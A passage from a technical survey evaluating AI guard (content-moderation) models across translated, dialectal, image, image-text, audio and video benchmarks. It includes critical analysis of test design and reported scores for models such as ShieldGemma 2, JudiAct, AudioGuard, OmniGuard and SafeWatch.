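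Translation can also remove harmful content from a test set. *SalamahBench* reports that a translation model refused to translate some English prompts, so the Arabic test set was smaller. The missing prompts may well have been the most harmful ones. Other translation models soften insults or mistranslate slang, but the translated text keeps its original "harmful" label, so a guard model that correctly classifies the softened text as harmless is marked wrong.

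Translated text can also score as toxic more often than the original. *Aya Model* (2024) describes translating English prompts chosen because they were harmless. Only 0.3% of the English prompts scored as toxic, but translations into some languages consistently did so more often. The translations may have been cruder than the originals, or the toxicity scorer may have been stricter in those languages.

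Kumar and colleagues had people check 50 items in each language besides English. The average translation score was 81 out of 100, and majority labels for the English and translated versions almost always matched. But the same annotators labelled both versions, which probably made the labels more consistent. The annotators also often disagreed about what was harmful (agreement was 0.46 on a scale similar to kappa), so the matching labels are stronger evidence that translation preserved the apparent harm than that the labels were right.

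### Harms that belong to one place

A guard model can work well in a language and still miss what counts as harmful where people speak it. WildGuard scores 88.9 on its own prompts in English and 82.0 on a Chinese translation of them. On the Qwen team's Chinese test of politically sensitive topics, it scores 17.8, while Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 in strict mode. Qwen3Guard has a category for this subject, covering false information about government actions, historical events and public figures. WildGuard's low score therefore reflects its taxonomy more than its ability in Chinese.

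amalia-llm's *AMALIAGuard-4B* describes a guard model for European Portuguese whose taxonomy includes local law. The developers fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on 12 categories. Six are general harms such as violence and harassment, and the other six come from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR:

- extracting personal data
- misusing specially protected data, such as health records
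- violating the rules on consent
- obstructing people's rights over their data
- transferring data unlawfully across borders
- automated profiling

In one example, a user asks how to convince a customer that deleting their data will take two years because of bureaucracy. In another, an AI system advises a company to tick every consent box in advance because most users won't notice. Neither text discloses personal information or contains alarming words, so a guard model with a typical privacy category would probably miss both. Llama Guard 4 also missed most violations of this law in the test by Kang and colleagues.

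AMALIAGuard's training data combined about 15,000 examples generated by a language model, including borderline safe and unsafe cases, with translated items from WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. On held-out data made the same way, its F1 was 99.65, compared with 78 to 91 for Qwen3Guard models without this training. On a harder set of GDPR violations, recall was only 13% to 31%.

The developers say shared patterns in the generated text inflated the first result. They attribute the low recall to violations that require legal reasoning about context. For example, whether a request to send a customer list to another company is lawful may depend on where the company is and what the customers agreed to. Adding the right categories gives the model a label for such violations, but an operator still needs people to check compliance.

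One approach for languages with less data is to involve local speakers from the start. *AfriGuard* (2026) covers ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Wolof and Zulu. Each language had a coordinator and three annotators who lived where it is spoken. The taxonomy draws on African work on AI safety as well as the policies of American AI companies.

### Dialects

Variation within a language causes similar errors, which researchers noticed before guard models existed. De Wynter and colleagues recount that in 2019 Sap and colleagues traced bias in hate speech detection to annotators who were insensitive to African-American Vernacular English. If annotators mistake ordinary expressions in a dialect for insults, a classifier trained on their labels learns to treat features of the dialect as signs of harm. Training on more data with the same mistakes would reinforce the pattern.

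*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) devotes an appendix to racial bias and word-level cues in toxicity detection, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that Perspective gave inflated scores to harmless text associated with certain groups. These biases can still affect comparisons of guard models, such as the ranking by Harsh and colleagues, which relies mostly on Perspective's labels. Such a test could mark a guard model wrong for correctly passing harmless text in dialect.

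*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 moderation systems on Singlish, a creole based on English that also draws on Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Most systems flagged "jump down MRT track", which refers to Singapore's metro, as self-harm, although Singaporeans commonly use the phrase to express frustration. Translating it into standard English would probably keep the error, because the translation would still be read literally.

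The researchers also translated all 1,341 Singlish texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Three of the guard models had these F1 scores:

| Guard model | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |

WildGuard caught at most a few per cent of the harmful texts in Tamil, so its ability to handle Singlish probably comes from English. The higher scores are harder to interpret because about 77% of the texts are unsafe. A program that flagged everything would score about 87, higher than the average of any of the 13 systems. Llama Guard 4's better score in Tamil could mean it detects harm better there, or only that it flags more texts, harmful or not.

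The test is also deliberately hard, because more than a fifth of the texts came from a search for cases that five existing systems, including Llama Guard 3, got wrong. Language models assigned the final labels by majority vote, and their average agreement with human annotators was a kappa of 0.70. The scores therefore don't show how often these systems would fail on ordinary Singlish.

### Naming a group and attacking it

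Names of social groups appear often in hateful text, so a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of harm. It may then flag "I'm deaf and looking for a flat". Another classifier may depend on slurs and miss "Deaf people shouldn't be allowed to rent here". Both sentences name the same group and neither contains a slur, so a classifier that used only those two features would give them the same score and get one wrong at any threshold. To get both right, it has to use what the sentence says about the group.

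Hu found both errors in general-purpose models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless statement a person made about themselves, while OLMo-2-7B passed an exclusionary statement with no explicit slur. The first error silences members of a group, and the second leaves them exposed to abuse.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven moderation systems on hate speech and found that classifications depended on both the system and the group targeted. A platform that switches systems may therefore protect some groups more and others less, even if the overall F1 stays the same.

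An operator can look for such differences by writing harmless and hostile sentences, changing only the name of the group, and comparing error rates across groups. Speakers of the relevant language or dialect should check the results, because the same sentence can be an insult about one group and a statement of fact about another.

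## Images, and images combined with text

A language model processes lists of numbers, so a guard model can accept a picture once an image encoder has turned it into lists of the same kind. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) summarises one encoder design, the Vision Transformer. It cuts the picture into square patches, flattens each patch into a row of numbers, and runs the sequence through a transformer, the type of network most language models use. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 784 patches of 768 numbers each (three colour values per pixel). The encoder produces a vector for each patch that also reflects the rest of the picture. A further layer converts these vectors to the size of the language model's token vectors, and the language model then processes patches and words together. The guard model can give its verdict in any of the ways that text models do.

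Developers often fine-tune only the language model and leave the image encoder unchanged. Shieldstral's developers did this when they fine-tuned Pixtral. This saves effort, but if the encoder loses a detail, such as a small symbol or the print on a label, fine-tuning the language model can't recover it.

### Why labelled images are scarce

According to *Shieldstral*, public image moderation datasets are fewer and smaller than text datasets and cover narrower taxonomies. Its developers used 14 categories for images and 73 narrow categories for the text they generated. Some images are also hard to collect because possessing them is a crime.

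Google's developers got around the shortage in two ways when they built ShieldGemma 2, a 4-billion-parameter guard model for images. First, they used a language model to combine topics, settings, regions and artistic styles into descriptions, and an image generator to turn these into about 10,000 pictures for each of three policies. They also took 120,000 pictures from about 10 billion web images. To find likely violations, they ran a text classifier on the captions and kept pictures whose captions had more than a 10% chance of breaking a policy. A harmful picture with a harmless caption would rarely pass that filter, so the web images probably under-represent harm that is visible only in the picture.

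Gemini 2 Flash, a general-purpose model, labelled ShieldGemma 2's training images using the written policies and a few worked examples. Google's team therefore needed little human annotation, but ShieldGemma 2 could inherit Gemini's mistakes, as text guard models can inherit GPT-4's.

### LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2

In 2024, Helff and colleagues released LlavaGuard, a family of vision-language models fine-tuned to assess images against a written taxonomy. ShieldGemma 2 also takes a policy as input, one per pass, with default policies for sexually explicit, dangerous and violent images. Because the image comes first in the input, the software can process it once and reuse the result for each policy.

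Its score resembles Shieldstral's comparison of "yes" and "no", with two added settings, T and α:

s = (exp(LL_yes / T) + α) / (exp(LL_yes / T) + exp(LL_no / T) + 2α)

LL_yes and LL_no are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the two words. T controls how extreme the scores are, and α pulls uncertain scores towards 0.5. For example, the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.002 and "no" 0.001 because other words are much more likely. With T at 1 and no α, the score would be 0.67, which looks like a moderately confident prediction of a violation. Setting α to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.50.

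Google's team tested the model on about 500 generated images per policy. The last column below is calculated from the published precision, recall and share of harmful images.

| Model | F1, sexual | F1, dangerous | F1, violent | Harmless images flagged (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 (4B) | 88.6 | 93.7 | 85.0 | 8%, 9%, 10% |
| Gemma 3 (4B, general-purpose) | 82.5 | 84.2 | 80.1 | 16%, 61%, 11% |
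| GPT-4o mini (general-purpose) | 80.3 | 91.0 | 57.3 | 29%, 37%, 70% |
| LlavaGuard (7B), Google's policy | 80.0 | 85.8 | 57.0 | 31%, 39%, 71% |
| LlavaGuard (7B), its own policy | 63.0 | 80.3 | 53.8 | 66%, 100%, 81% |
| A program that flags everything | 56.1 | 80.2 | 48.5 | 100%, 100%, 100% |

With its own policy, LlavaGuard flagged essentially every image in the "dangerous" set, and its F1 of 80.3 is what a program that flagged everything would get. Google's pipeline made the images to test the edges of Google's policies, so even the harmless ones probably show weapons, fighting or partial nudity, and LlavaGuard may well have been right to flag them under its own policy. When given Google's policy, it flagged 39% of the harmless images in the dangerous set, down from 100%, but it still flagged 71% of those in the violence set.

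The comparison also favours ShieldGemma 2 because the test images, though held out from training, came from much the same pipeline as its training images, so the test was not out-of-distribution.

Training on deliberately difficult examples accounts for part of ShieldGemma 2's accuracy. Its developers wrote image descriptions that an earlier, text-only ShieldGemma misclassified, judged against a much larger Gemini model, and added images made from those descriptions to the training data. This raised F1 by 2.4 points on dangerous images and 2.7 on violent ones, but made no difference on sexual ones.

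### What relabelling does to a test

Google's team also tested on an outside dataset, UnsafeBench, a public set of roughly 10,000 images with 11 types of unsafe content. They kept 603 test images from the three categories closest to their own policies and relabelled them. Many images originally labelled unsafe were now labelled safe. So few images still counted as dangerous or violent that the team reported only figures on false alarms for those two policies.

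On sexual images, ShieldGemma 2 had the highest F1, 64.2, compared with 57.1 for GPT-4o mini and 42.1 for LlavaGuard with Google's policy. ShieldGemma 2's F1 was 24 points higher on Google's own test. Some of the gap may be because Google's test had a larger share of harmful images, which raises F1 by itself.

In the violence category, ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 4% of harmless images, while LlavaGuard, using its own policy, wrongly flagged 87%. But Google's annotators had relabelled many of those images as harmless, so LlavaGuard's apparent errors may match UnsafeBench's original labels. In the dangerous content category, ShieldGemma 2 caught every harmful image, while GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 each caught 80%. The category may have contained as few as five harmful images, since catching four of five would give that figure.

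Relabelling is still reasonable for an operator who wants to know how well a model enforces one policy. But the resulting scores are a poor guide for anyone with a different policy and aren't comparable with UnsafeBench scores based on the original labels.

### Guard models built for conversations

Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's guard model for conversations about images, classified every item as safe on three image-only tests, so its F1 score was 0 on each. The likely cause is that the tests contained no conversation. In a conversation, the verdict depends on what the user asks about the image or what the AI system answers. Without either, the model may treat the image as an exchange in which nobody has asked for anything harmful.

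Its successor, Llama Guard 4, also did comparatively badly on image tests, and *Shieldstral* attributes this to the same focus on conversations. The paper used three tests: VLGuard (1,000 items), UnsafeBench (2,037) and LlavaGuard's own test (720). The Shieldstral model had the highest average F1, 83.8, and led on VLGuard and UnsafeBench. OmniGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model that also accepts sound and video, came second with an average of 77.6. Llama Guard 4 therefore averaged less than OmniGuard, despite having 12 billion parameters.

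LlavaGuard-7B led on the third test with 81.4, which is unsurprising because its training data come from the same project. Shieldstral's developers kept all the test items out of training, but the tests could still be in-distribution. UnsafeBench, for example, has about 8,000 images outside its test set that a developer could train on.

Conversations about images give a fairer comparison for Llama Guard 4. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on two public datasets that combine pictures with questions and answers. The paper's own model, JudiAct, is described below. GuardReasoner-VL, which handles text and images, is a relative of GuardReasoner-Omni.

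| Model | F1, BeaverTails-V answers | F1, SPA-VL requests | F1, SPA-VL answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 49.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni (7B) | 60.3 | 62.2 | 59.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-Eco (3B) | 64.4 | 84.3 | 72.4 |
| Shieldstral (3B) | 76.5 | 68.1 | 66.8 |
| JudiAct (4B) | 79.7 | 68.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-VL (8B, general-purpose) | 70.7 | 60.0 | 69.2 |

Llama Guard 4 scored lowest in all three columns even though the format should suit it, so missing text doesn't fully explain its weakness on images. A narrower taxonomy could also lower its scores, as it seems to on profanity.

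He and colleagues drew some of JudiAct's training data from SPA-VL but don't list BeaverTails-V among their main sources. JudiAct still came first on BeaverTails-V and trailed GuardReasoner-VL-Eco by 16 points on SPA-VL's requests, so in this case training on data from the same source as a benchmark didn't guarantee a lead on it.

### Danger that neither part shows alone

Suppose a user sends a photograph of children's skates beside a pond with a thin sheet of ice and writes, "Where should they start?" The photograph and the question are each harmless alone, but together they suggest that children are about to skate on thin ice. A guard model that checks each part separately will pass both.

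Shieldstral's training doesn't prepare it well for such cases. For an image with text, its developers created one question about the image, one about the text, and one about the two together. They labelled the combination unsafe if either part was unsafe, and safe otherwise. The pond example would be labelled safe under that rule, so training on these labels teaches the model to ignore danger that comes only from the combination.

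Overlaid text can make a harmless image harmful, as when a pleasant photograph carries a threatening caption. *ShieldGemma 2* lists harm that arises from the combination of an image and its overlaid text as outside the model's scope. The model also takes only a single image, not a conversation that mixes several images with text.

He and colleagues tested combined meaning with groups of four cases that cross two pictures with two requests. In one group, both pictures show parts of the same lifting sling:

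| | The user wants to lift a load | The user wants to use it in a lesson, unloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Frayed part visible | Risk | No risk |
| No damage visible | No established risk | No risk |

A model that used only the picture would give both cases in the top row the same label and get one wrong. One that used only the request would make a similar mistake in the first column. (The user with the second picture should still get a warning to check the whole sling before lifting, because the damage may lie outside the frame.)

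To learn such distinctions, JudiAct first writes three short notes on what the input establishes, what condition decides whether help is safe, and how the rules apply. It then uses the notes and the original input to choose one of four actions: allow, warn, review (ask for missing information) or refuse. If a photograph shows a fire and the user asks where the lift is, JudiAct should warn the user and help them find a safe way out instead of refusing.

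One part of the training loss compares the correct labels for a group with every other way of distributing the same labels:

L_match = −log [ exp(score of the correct assignment) / Σ exp(score of each possible assignment) ]

An assignment's score is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to its labels. The sling group has four cases and one "risk" label, so there are four possible assignments. If the model gives "risk" the same probability in all four cases, each assignment has a probability of 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. Raising the probability of "risk" equally in every case doesn't change the loss. If the log-odds of "risk" are 2 higher in the correct case than in the other three, the correct assignment's probability rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34.

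This loss had a small effect, raising macro F1 on combined image-and-request risk from 49.2 to 50.5. A second training stage raised it to 52.7. JudiAct labelled all four cases correctly in 19 of the 60 groups where the effect of changing the request depended on the picture. Two general-purpose Qwen models did so in none, but their scores may be a poor measure of how well they understand images. The smaller one probably misused the three-way label format. Its macro F1 was 6.0, and always giving the same label would score higher than that if the label were right more than about a tenth of the time.

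### How guard models do on such pairs

JudiBench, He and colleagues' own test, has 2,371 requests and 2,903 candidate answers, each labelled with one of the four actions. On requests, JudiAct had a macro F1 of 75.3, compared with 34.5 for Llama Guard 4, 29.7 for GuardReasoner-VL-7B and 22.0 for Shieldstral. The existing guard models had been trained to choose between two labels, not four, so they were also being tested on an unfamiliar task. When the researchers merged the four actions into "proceed" and "withhold" and let GuardReasoner-VL-7B use its normal output, it scored 80.0 to JudiAct's 88.1, which reduced the gap between them from 46 points to 8.

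The remaining gap may still overstate JudiAct's advantage, because the researchers built its training set and JudiBench by the same process. They kept all variants of a situation together when splitting the data, and a search across all their tests found no complete copies of training items. They acknowledge that the search could miss paraphrases and differently cropped pictures.

MSSBench, made by other researchers, pairs each request with a safe scene and an unsafe one. He and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-4B answer the requests and placed each guard model either before or after it. Scores average the accuracy on safe scenes and on unsafe ones, so a system that treated every scene alike would get 50.

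| Guard model | Placed before the answer | Placed after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Shieldstral | 57.7 | 57.3 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (7B) | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni (7B) | 62.1 | 56.7 |
| JudiAct | 64.7 | 61.6 |

Most of the guard models barely improved on having no guard. Even JudiAct, which was trained for this problem, gained only seven points. It did much better on the part of MSSBench with unsafe physical tasks, where accuracy was 63% with JudiAct placed first and 84% with it placed second. When the small Qwen model acted as the guard, accuracy in those positions was 12% and 6%.

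No guard model clearly helped on SIUO, which tests images and requests that are harmless separately but dangerous together. An answer counts only if it is both safe and useful. The system scored 47.3% without a guard and between 18.6% and 47.9% with one. These percentages are consistent with a test of 167 items, which would make the best result only one item better than using no guard. Replacing a dangerous answer with a refusal makes it safe but not useful, so a guard model that can only block has almost no way to raise the score. The SIUO scores therefore don't show how many dangerous pairs the guard models detected.

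A guard that blocks too much can still score well on tests that measure only safety. When GuardReasoner-Omni ran before the model answered, 99.96% of responses were safe on VLSBench, a set of harmful image-and-text requests. But on the four tests that also measure helpfulness, the average score fell from 67.2 without a guard to 47.8.

Some tests of combined meaning don't require the image. He and colleagues cite the finding behind VLSBench that the text of a request often reveals what is dangerous in the image, so a model can get the right label from the text alone. An operator can check by rerunning the test without the images, and if the score hardly changes, the test measures text classification.

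### A classifier for images of child abuse

On November 16, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A model card describes how a model was built and tested and where it fails. Platforms find known CSAM images by hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of verified material. A classifier has to find images that nobody has catalogued, so its value depends on how well it generalises.

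Developers of such classifiers had published little about them. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, from earlier this year, listed what safety teams could not find out when choosing a tool, including how many AI-generated images it misses, whether gender and skin tone affect its errors, and whether it works as well on video as on still images. OpenAI's model card answers some of these questions. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), it is the first model card for a CSAM classifier and reports results for photographic and AI-generated material and by age, race and sex. It also says OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video.

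The card separates offline evaluation, on held-out data, from online evaluation, on images that users uploaded. According to ROOST, the card explains that precision can differ greatly between the two. Abusive images are probably much rarer among uploads than in the held-out data, which alone would lower precision.

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also reported that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to contain abuse. This is the same result stated differently, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1.9. Reviewers would have about half as many images to look at, but the estimate doesn't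 show how many abusive images both tools missed.

Three early partners reported figures that measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM, a measure of precision at a high threshold. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, a measure of recall for one kind of material.

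The card's most serious finding is a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups listed. The miss rate for images tagged as showing Black children was therefore about 38.7%, two and a half to four times the 9.7% to 15.5% for the other groups.

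Recall is calculated only on abusive images, so differences in how common abuse is across the groups can't explain the gap. Possible causes include differences in the images, for example if those in one group were darker or of lower quality, and too few training examples. Rodriguez and colleagues call on OpenAI to investigate the causes. They also point out that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the card can't show which visual features lead to the errors. ROOST adds that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children.

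Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap and expect other classifiers to have similar ones, but no other developer publishes comparable figures. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, whose free moderation tool, Coop, offered the classifier at launch, so their assessment isn't fully independent of OpenAI.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the tests because OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier on restricted data from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives CSAM reports. Results on those cases may not hold elsewhere, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on the British police database to perform differently. The card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools.

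## Speech, sound and video

Unlike a still picture, speech and video spread the evidence over seconds or minutes, so developers have to choose how much of the recording a guard model receives. They can give the model a spoken threat as a transcript or as sound, and they usually give it a one-minute video as a handful of frames.

### Transcribing speech or judging the sound

The simplest way to moderate speech is to transcribe it automatically and give the transcript to a text guard model, which can be trained on far more labelled data than exists for audio. But a transcript leaves out tone of voice, the speaker's age and identity, and sounds such as gunshots. The alternative is to process the sound itself. An audio encoder turns the recording into vectors, which a classifier or language model uses to judge whether the content is harmful.

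*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) compared detecting toxicity from sound with detecting it from transcripts, using the same small classifier design for both. An encoder converts the clip or its transcript into a single vector, and three small layers turn that vector into a toxicity score. The paper reports AUC, the chance that a random toxic clip scores higher than a random harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). On English test clips, AUC was 0.63 from sound and 0.75 from transcripts. Detoxify, an existing text classifier, reached 0.71 on transcripts.

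Classifying the audio directly therefore worked worse overall than classifying transcripts, but the comparison was biased towards transcripts. The researchers chose the encoder because a classifier trained on its output in one language also works in others, so the encoder may preserve what a sentence means and discard much of how it sounds. They also ran Detoxify on transcripts to find likely toxic clips, which would rarely pick out a clip that is toxic only because of the speaker's tone.

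### A sound classifier beside a transcript classifier

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) combines both methods. SoundGuard, a small network on top of a speaker-recognition encoder, scores a recording for a child's voice, for the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and for sounds such as gunfire, screams and forced entry. ContentGuard transcribes any speech and classifies the transcript as safe or as one of 15 kinds of harm. The researchers converted ContentGuard's training texts to speech and back to text so that the classifier would handle transcription errors better, which raised its accuracy on spoken content from 90.2% to 93.6%.

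Rules then combine the scores. A rule applies if

s_k ≥ τ_k for every sound cue k in the rule, and c_j ≥ τ_j for every content risk j in the rule

where s and c are the scores from SoundGuard and ContentGuard, and τ is a threshold. Suppose a rule blocks sexual content in a child's voice, with both thresholds at 0.5. A clip that scores 0.8 for a child's voice and 0.6 for sexual content triggers the rule. The same words in a voice that scores 0.1 do not, though a separate rule might still block them. An operator can change the rules without retraining either classifier. However, a rule with two conditions fails if either classifier misses its part. With every threshold raised from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy on speech fell from 83% to 33%.

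Kang and colleagues also built a test, AudioSafetyBench, with 13,535 recordings in English. They cloned the voices of public figures, generated speech in children's voices and collected clips of harmful sounds. An item counts as correct only if the model gets both the sound and the content right. The results for speech were:

| Model | Content right | Speaker right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
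| AudioGuard | 93.6% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3 (general-purpose) | 93.4% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-Audio (general-purpose) | 84.6% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni (general-purpose) | 82.4% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 (general-purpose) | 52.3% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

Gemini 3 was as good as AudioGuard at classifying what people said. AudioGuard's large lead comes from naming the speaker. The general-purpose models had to answer with a celebrity's name, "Child" or "Unknown Speaker", while SoundGuard had been trained on a fixed list of names. A company that offers voice cloning needs to recognise protected voices, but a filter for a voice assistant may rarely need to.

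The published figures also have problems. The last two columns are identical for every model, so no model ever named the speaker correctly but got the content wrong. That is hard to believe of Audio Flamingo 3, which misjudged the content of almost half the clips. Other figures contradict the scoring rule. On a set of recordings made with a commercial voice generator, AudioGuard got both parts right 89.0% of the time but the sound right only 79.0% of the time, which is impossible if both scores cover the same items. The overall averages (87.1% for AudioGuard and 74.0% for Gemini 3) are therefore weak evidence of how far apart the models are.

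AudioGuard's advantage on sounds without speech is plausible, because a transcript of them contains nothing to classify. But the instruction for the general-purpose models covered only the speaker and the safety of the content, and did not mention sounds. Asking them directly about gunfire or screams would be a fairer test.

### Text read aloud and recorded speech

Guard models score very differently on written prompts read aloud by a program than on recordings of people talking. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, tested their guard model, OmniGuard, on both. (They are a different team from the one behind GuardReasoner-Omni.) They converted WildGuard's test prompts to speech to make WildGuard-TTS, and for recorded speech they used 1,945 English clips from MuTox, 324 of them toxic. The middle columns below are calculated from the published F1 and accuracy.

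| Model | F1, WildGuard-TTS | MuTox, toxic clips caught | MuTox, harmless clips flagged | F1, MuTox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard (7B) | 87.8 | 57% | 21% | 43.7 |
| OmniGuard (3B) | 88.4 | 60% | 25% | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o (general-purpose) | 81.6 | 64% | 34% | 38.7 |
| Kimi-Audio (7B, general-purpose) | 77.4 | 57% | 29% | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B, general-purpose) | 78.8 | 85% | 74% | 30.8 |
| A program that flags everything | 56–66 | 100% | 100% | 28.6 |

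GuardReasoner-Omni shows the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues report that the 7B version has an F1 of 100 on a spoken version of AdvBench but 45.4 on MuTox. Like HarmBench, AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a high score is easy to get, and the general-purpose Qwen3-Omni scores 99.8. GuardReasoner-Omni still averages 86.0 over five audio tests because MuTox supplies only 15% of the items.

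A lack of training data does not explain the low scores. OmniGuard's training data included 13,617 English clips from MuTox, compared with 10,000 clips of synthetic speech. GuardReasoner-Omni was also trained on MuTox.

Part of the gap arises because the two datasets contain different proportions of harmful items. About 17% of the MuTox clips are toxic, while OmniGuard's published scores imply that between 39% and 50% of WildGuard-TTS is harmful. If the toxic share of MuTox were in that range and OmniGuard's error rates stayed the same, its F1 on MuTox would be between 60 and 64 instead of 43.7. The difference in proportions accounts for roughly two fifths of the 44-point gap. The rest reflects worse performance on MuTox, where OmniGuard misses more than 40% of the toxic clips.

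Recording quality probably contributes, because synthetic speech is clear, while MuTox's clips come from volunteers' recordings and the web. When Kang and colleagues mixed background noise into their own test, AudioGuard's accuracy on speech fell only from 83.2% to 79.3%, though real recordings can have other problems, such as strong accents or poor microphones. Poor sound doesn't seem to be the main problem, however, because the best AUC for classifiers reading good English transcripts was only 0.75.

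MuTox's labels are probably a larger cause. Costa-jussà and colleagues count profanity as toxic, along with hate speech, pornographic language, and threats or bullying, while many guard models learn categories closer to crime and dangerous advice. They told annotators to mark phrases such as "school sucks" as non-toxic, so the line between toxic and rude is thin. The clips last two to eight seconds and leave out the rest of the conversation, so it can be unclear whether a speaker is insulting someone or joking with a friend. Many of the harmless clips may also be hard to classify, because the search with Detoxify favoured speech with suspicious wording.

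Of the possible explanations, tone would matter most for choosing between sound and transcripts, but there is little evidence for it. Annotators could mark a clip as toxic because of an aggressive tone or a raised voice. But if many toxic clips depended on tone, the classifier that used sound should have done better than the one that used transcripts, and in English it did worse.

To separate these causes, a program could read MuTox's transcripts aloud in a neutral voice, and the guard models could classify the new recordings. If scores rose, the original sound quality would have been lowering them. If they hardly changed, the difficulty would come from the words and the labels. If they fell, the models would have been using the original voices.

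Zhu, Wen and colleagues found that training OmniGuard on written explanations as well as labels raised its average F1 over the two audio tests only slightly, from 63.7 to 65.8. Kimi-Audio wrote the audio explanations after receiving the correct labels, but its own F1 on MuTox is only 37.5, so its explanations of why a clip is toxic may be guesses.

### Which frames a guard model receives

One minute of video at 25 frames per second has 1,500 frames. At 256 tokens per frame, as in the model behind SafeWatch (described below), that comes to 384,000 tokens, far too many to process for every upload. Guard models therefore sample frames. Zhu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner-Omni on one frame per second, up to a limit of 128 frames per video. In a 90-minute video, that limit leaves one frame every 42 seconds, and an assault could easily fall between two of them.

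To test guard models made for still images on video, Zhu and colleagues took 16 evenly spaced frames from each video, checked each frame separately and flagged the video if any frame was flagged. This method ignores the order of events, so shuffling the frames would never change the verdict. Suppose a man walks past a bicycle, looks around, tugs at it and drags it away with the lock still on. The sequence suggests theft, but a single frame shows only a man beside a bicycle. Checking 16 frames separately also produces more false alarms, as does checking a long text in chunks.

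Some common video tests seem to require little information about the order of frames. SafeQwen2.5-VL, which judged frames one at a time, had an F1 of 85.0 on UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos. GuardReasoner-Omni processes the frames together and was trained on data from UCF-Crime, but scored only five points higher. A fight or an explosion is often recognisable in a single frame, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can follow a sequence. Shuffling the frames and rerunning the test would show whether the model uses their order.

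### SafeWatch

Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWatch*, designed an 8-billion-parameter guard model specifically for video. It works in five steps:

1. A small network cuts the video into events, such as a calm street followed by an attempted theft.
2. The model takes one frame from each event. The test videos last 61 seconds on average and have about seven events.
3. It processes each written policy separately and gives all the policies the same position in the input, so that their order should not matter.
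4. For each policy, it keeps the parts of the frames that are most relevant and discards the rest.
5. It writes a description of the video, a verdict for each policy and an explanation.

Sampling by event makes the model less likely to miss a short incident, and the sampled frames stay in order. But a single frame can't show movement within an event, such as whether a hand is striking someone or helping them up.

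The fourth step saves computation by discarding video tokens. Discarding 90% of them lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while discarding 95% lowered it by about seven. The third step corrected a bias in the underlying model, InternVL2-8B, which attended more to policies near the start of the list. However, when Chen and colleagues shuffled and reworded the policies, SafeWatch's average accuracy was 64.7%, compared with about 72% for the original wording. If order no longer matters, the rewording must have caused most of that drop.

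SafeWatch was trained on about 200,000 videos from SafeWatch-Bench, which covers six kinds of harm. Several AI models proposed and debated each label, and people checked samples from every batch. On real videos held out from the same collection, SafeWatch averaged 72.6% accuracy, compared with 43.4% for GPT-4o. When the models had to give only labels, without a description or explanation, SafeWatch scored 91.4% and GPT-4o scored 82.2%, so the answer format accounts for much of the 29-point lead.

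Most of SafeWatch's improvement over its starting model came from the data. Ordinary fine-tuning on SafeWatch-Bench raised accuracy from 29.1% to 62.0%, and the new architecture and training stages added another 10.6 points. OmniGuard-7B, which has no such special design for video, had an F1 of 90.9 on SafeWatch-Bench. Its developers could not get the SafeWatch-Bench training set, but they trained on several of the older datasets that Chen and colleagues had used to build it.

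### SafeWatch and GuardReasoner-Omni on the same tests

Zhu and colleagues compared the accuracy of GuardReasoner-Omni and SafeWatch on three tests. XD-Violence contains violent and non-violent videos, and the Fake Video Corpus (FVC) contains debunked and verified user-posted videos. The last column shows how a program that flagged everything would score on the videos Chen and colleagues used.

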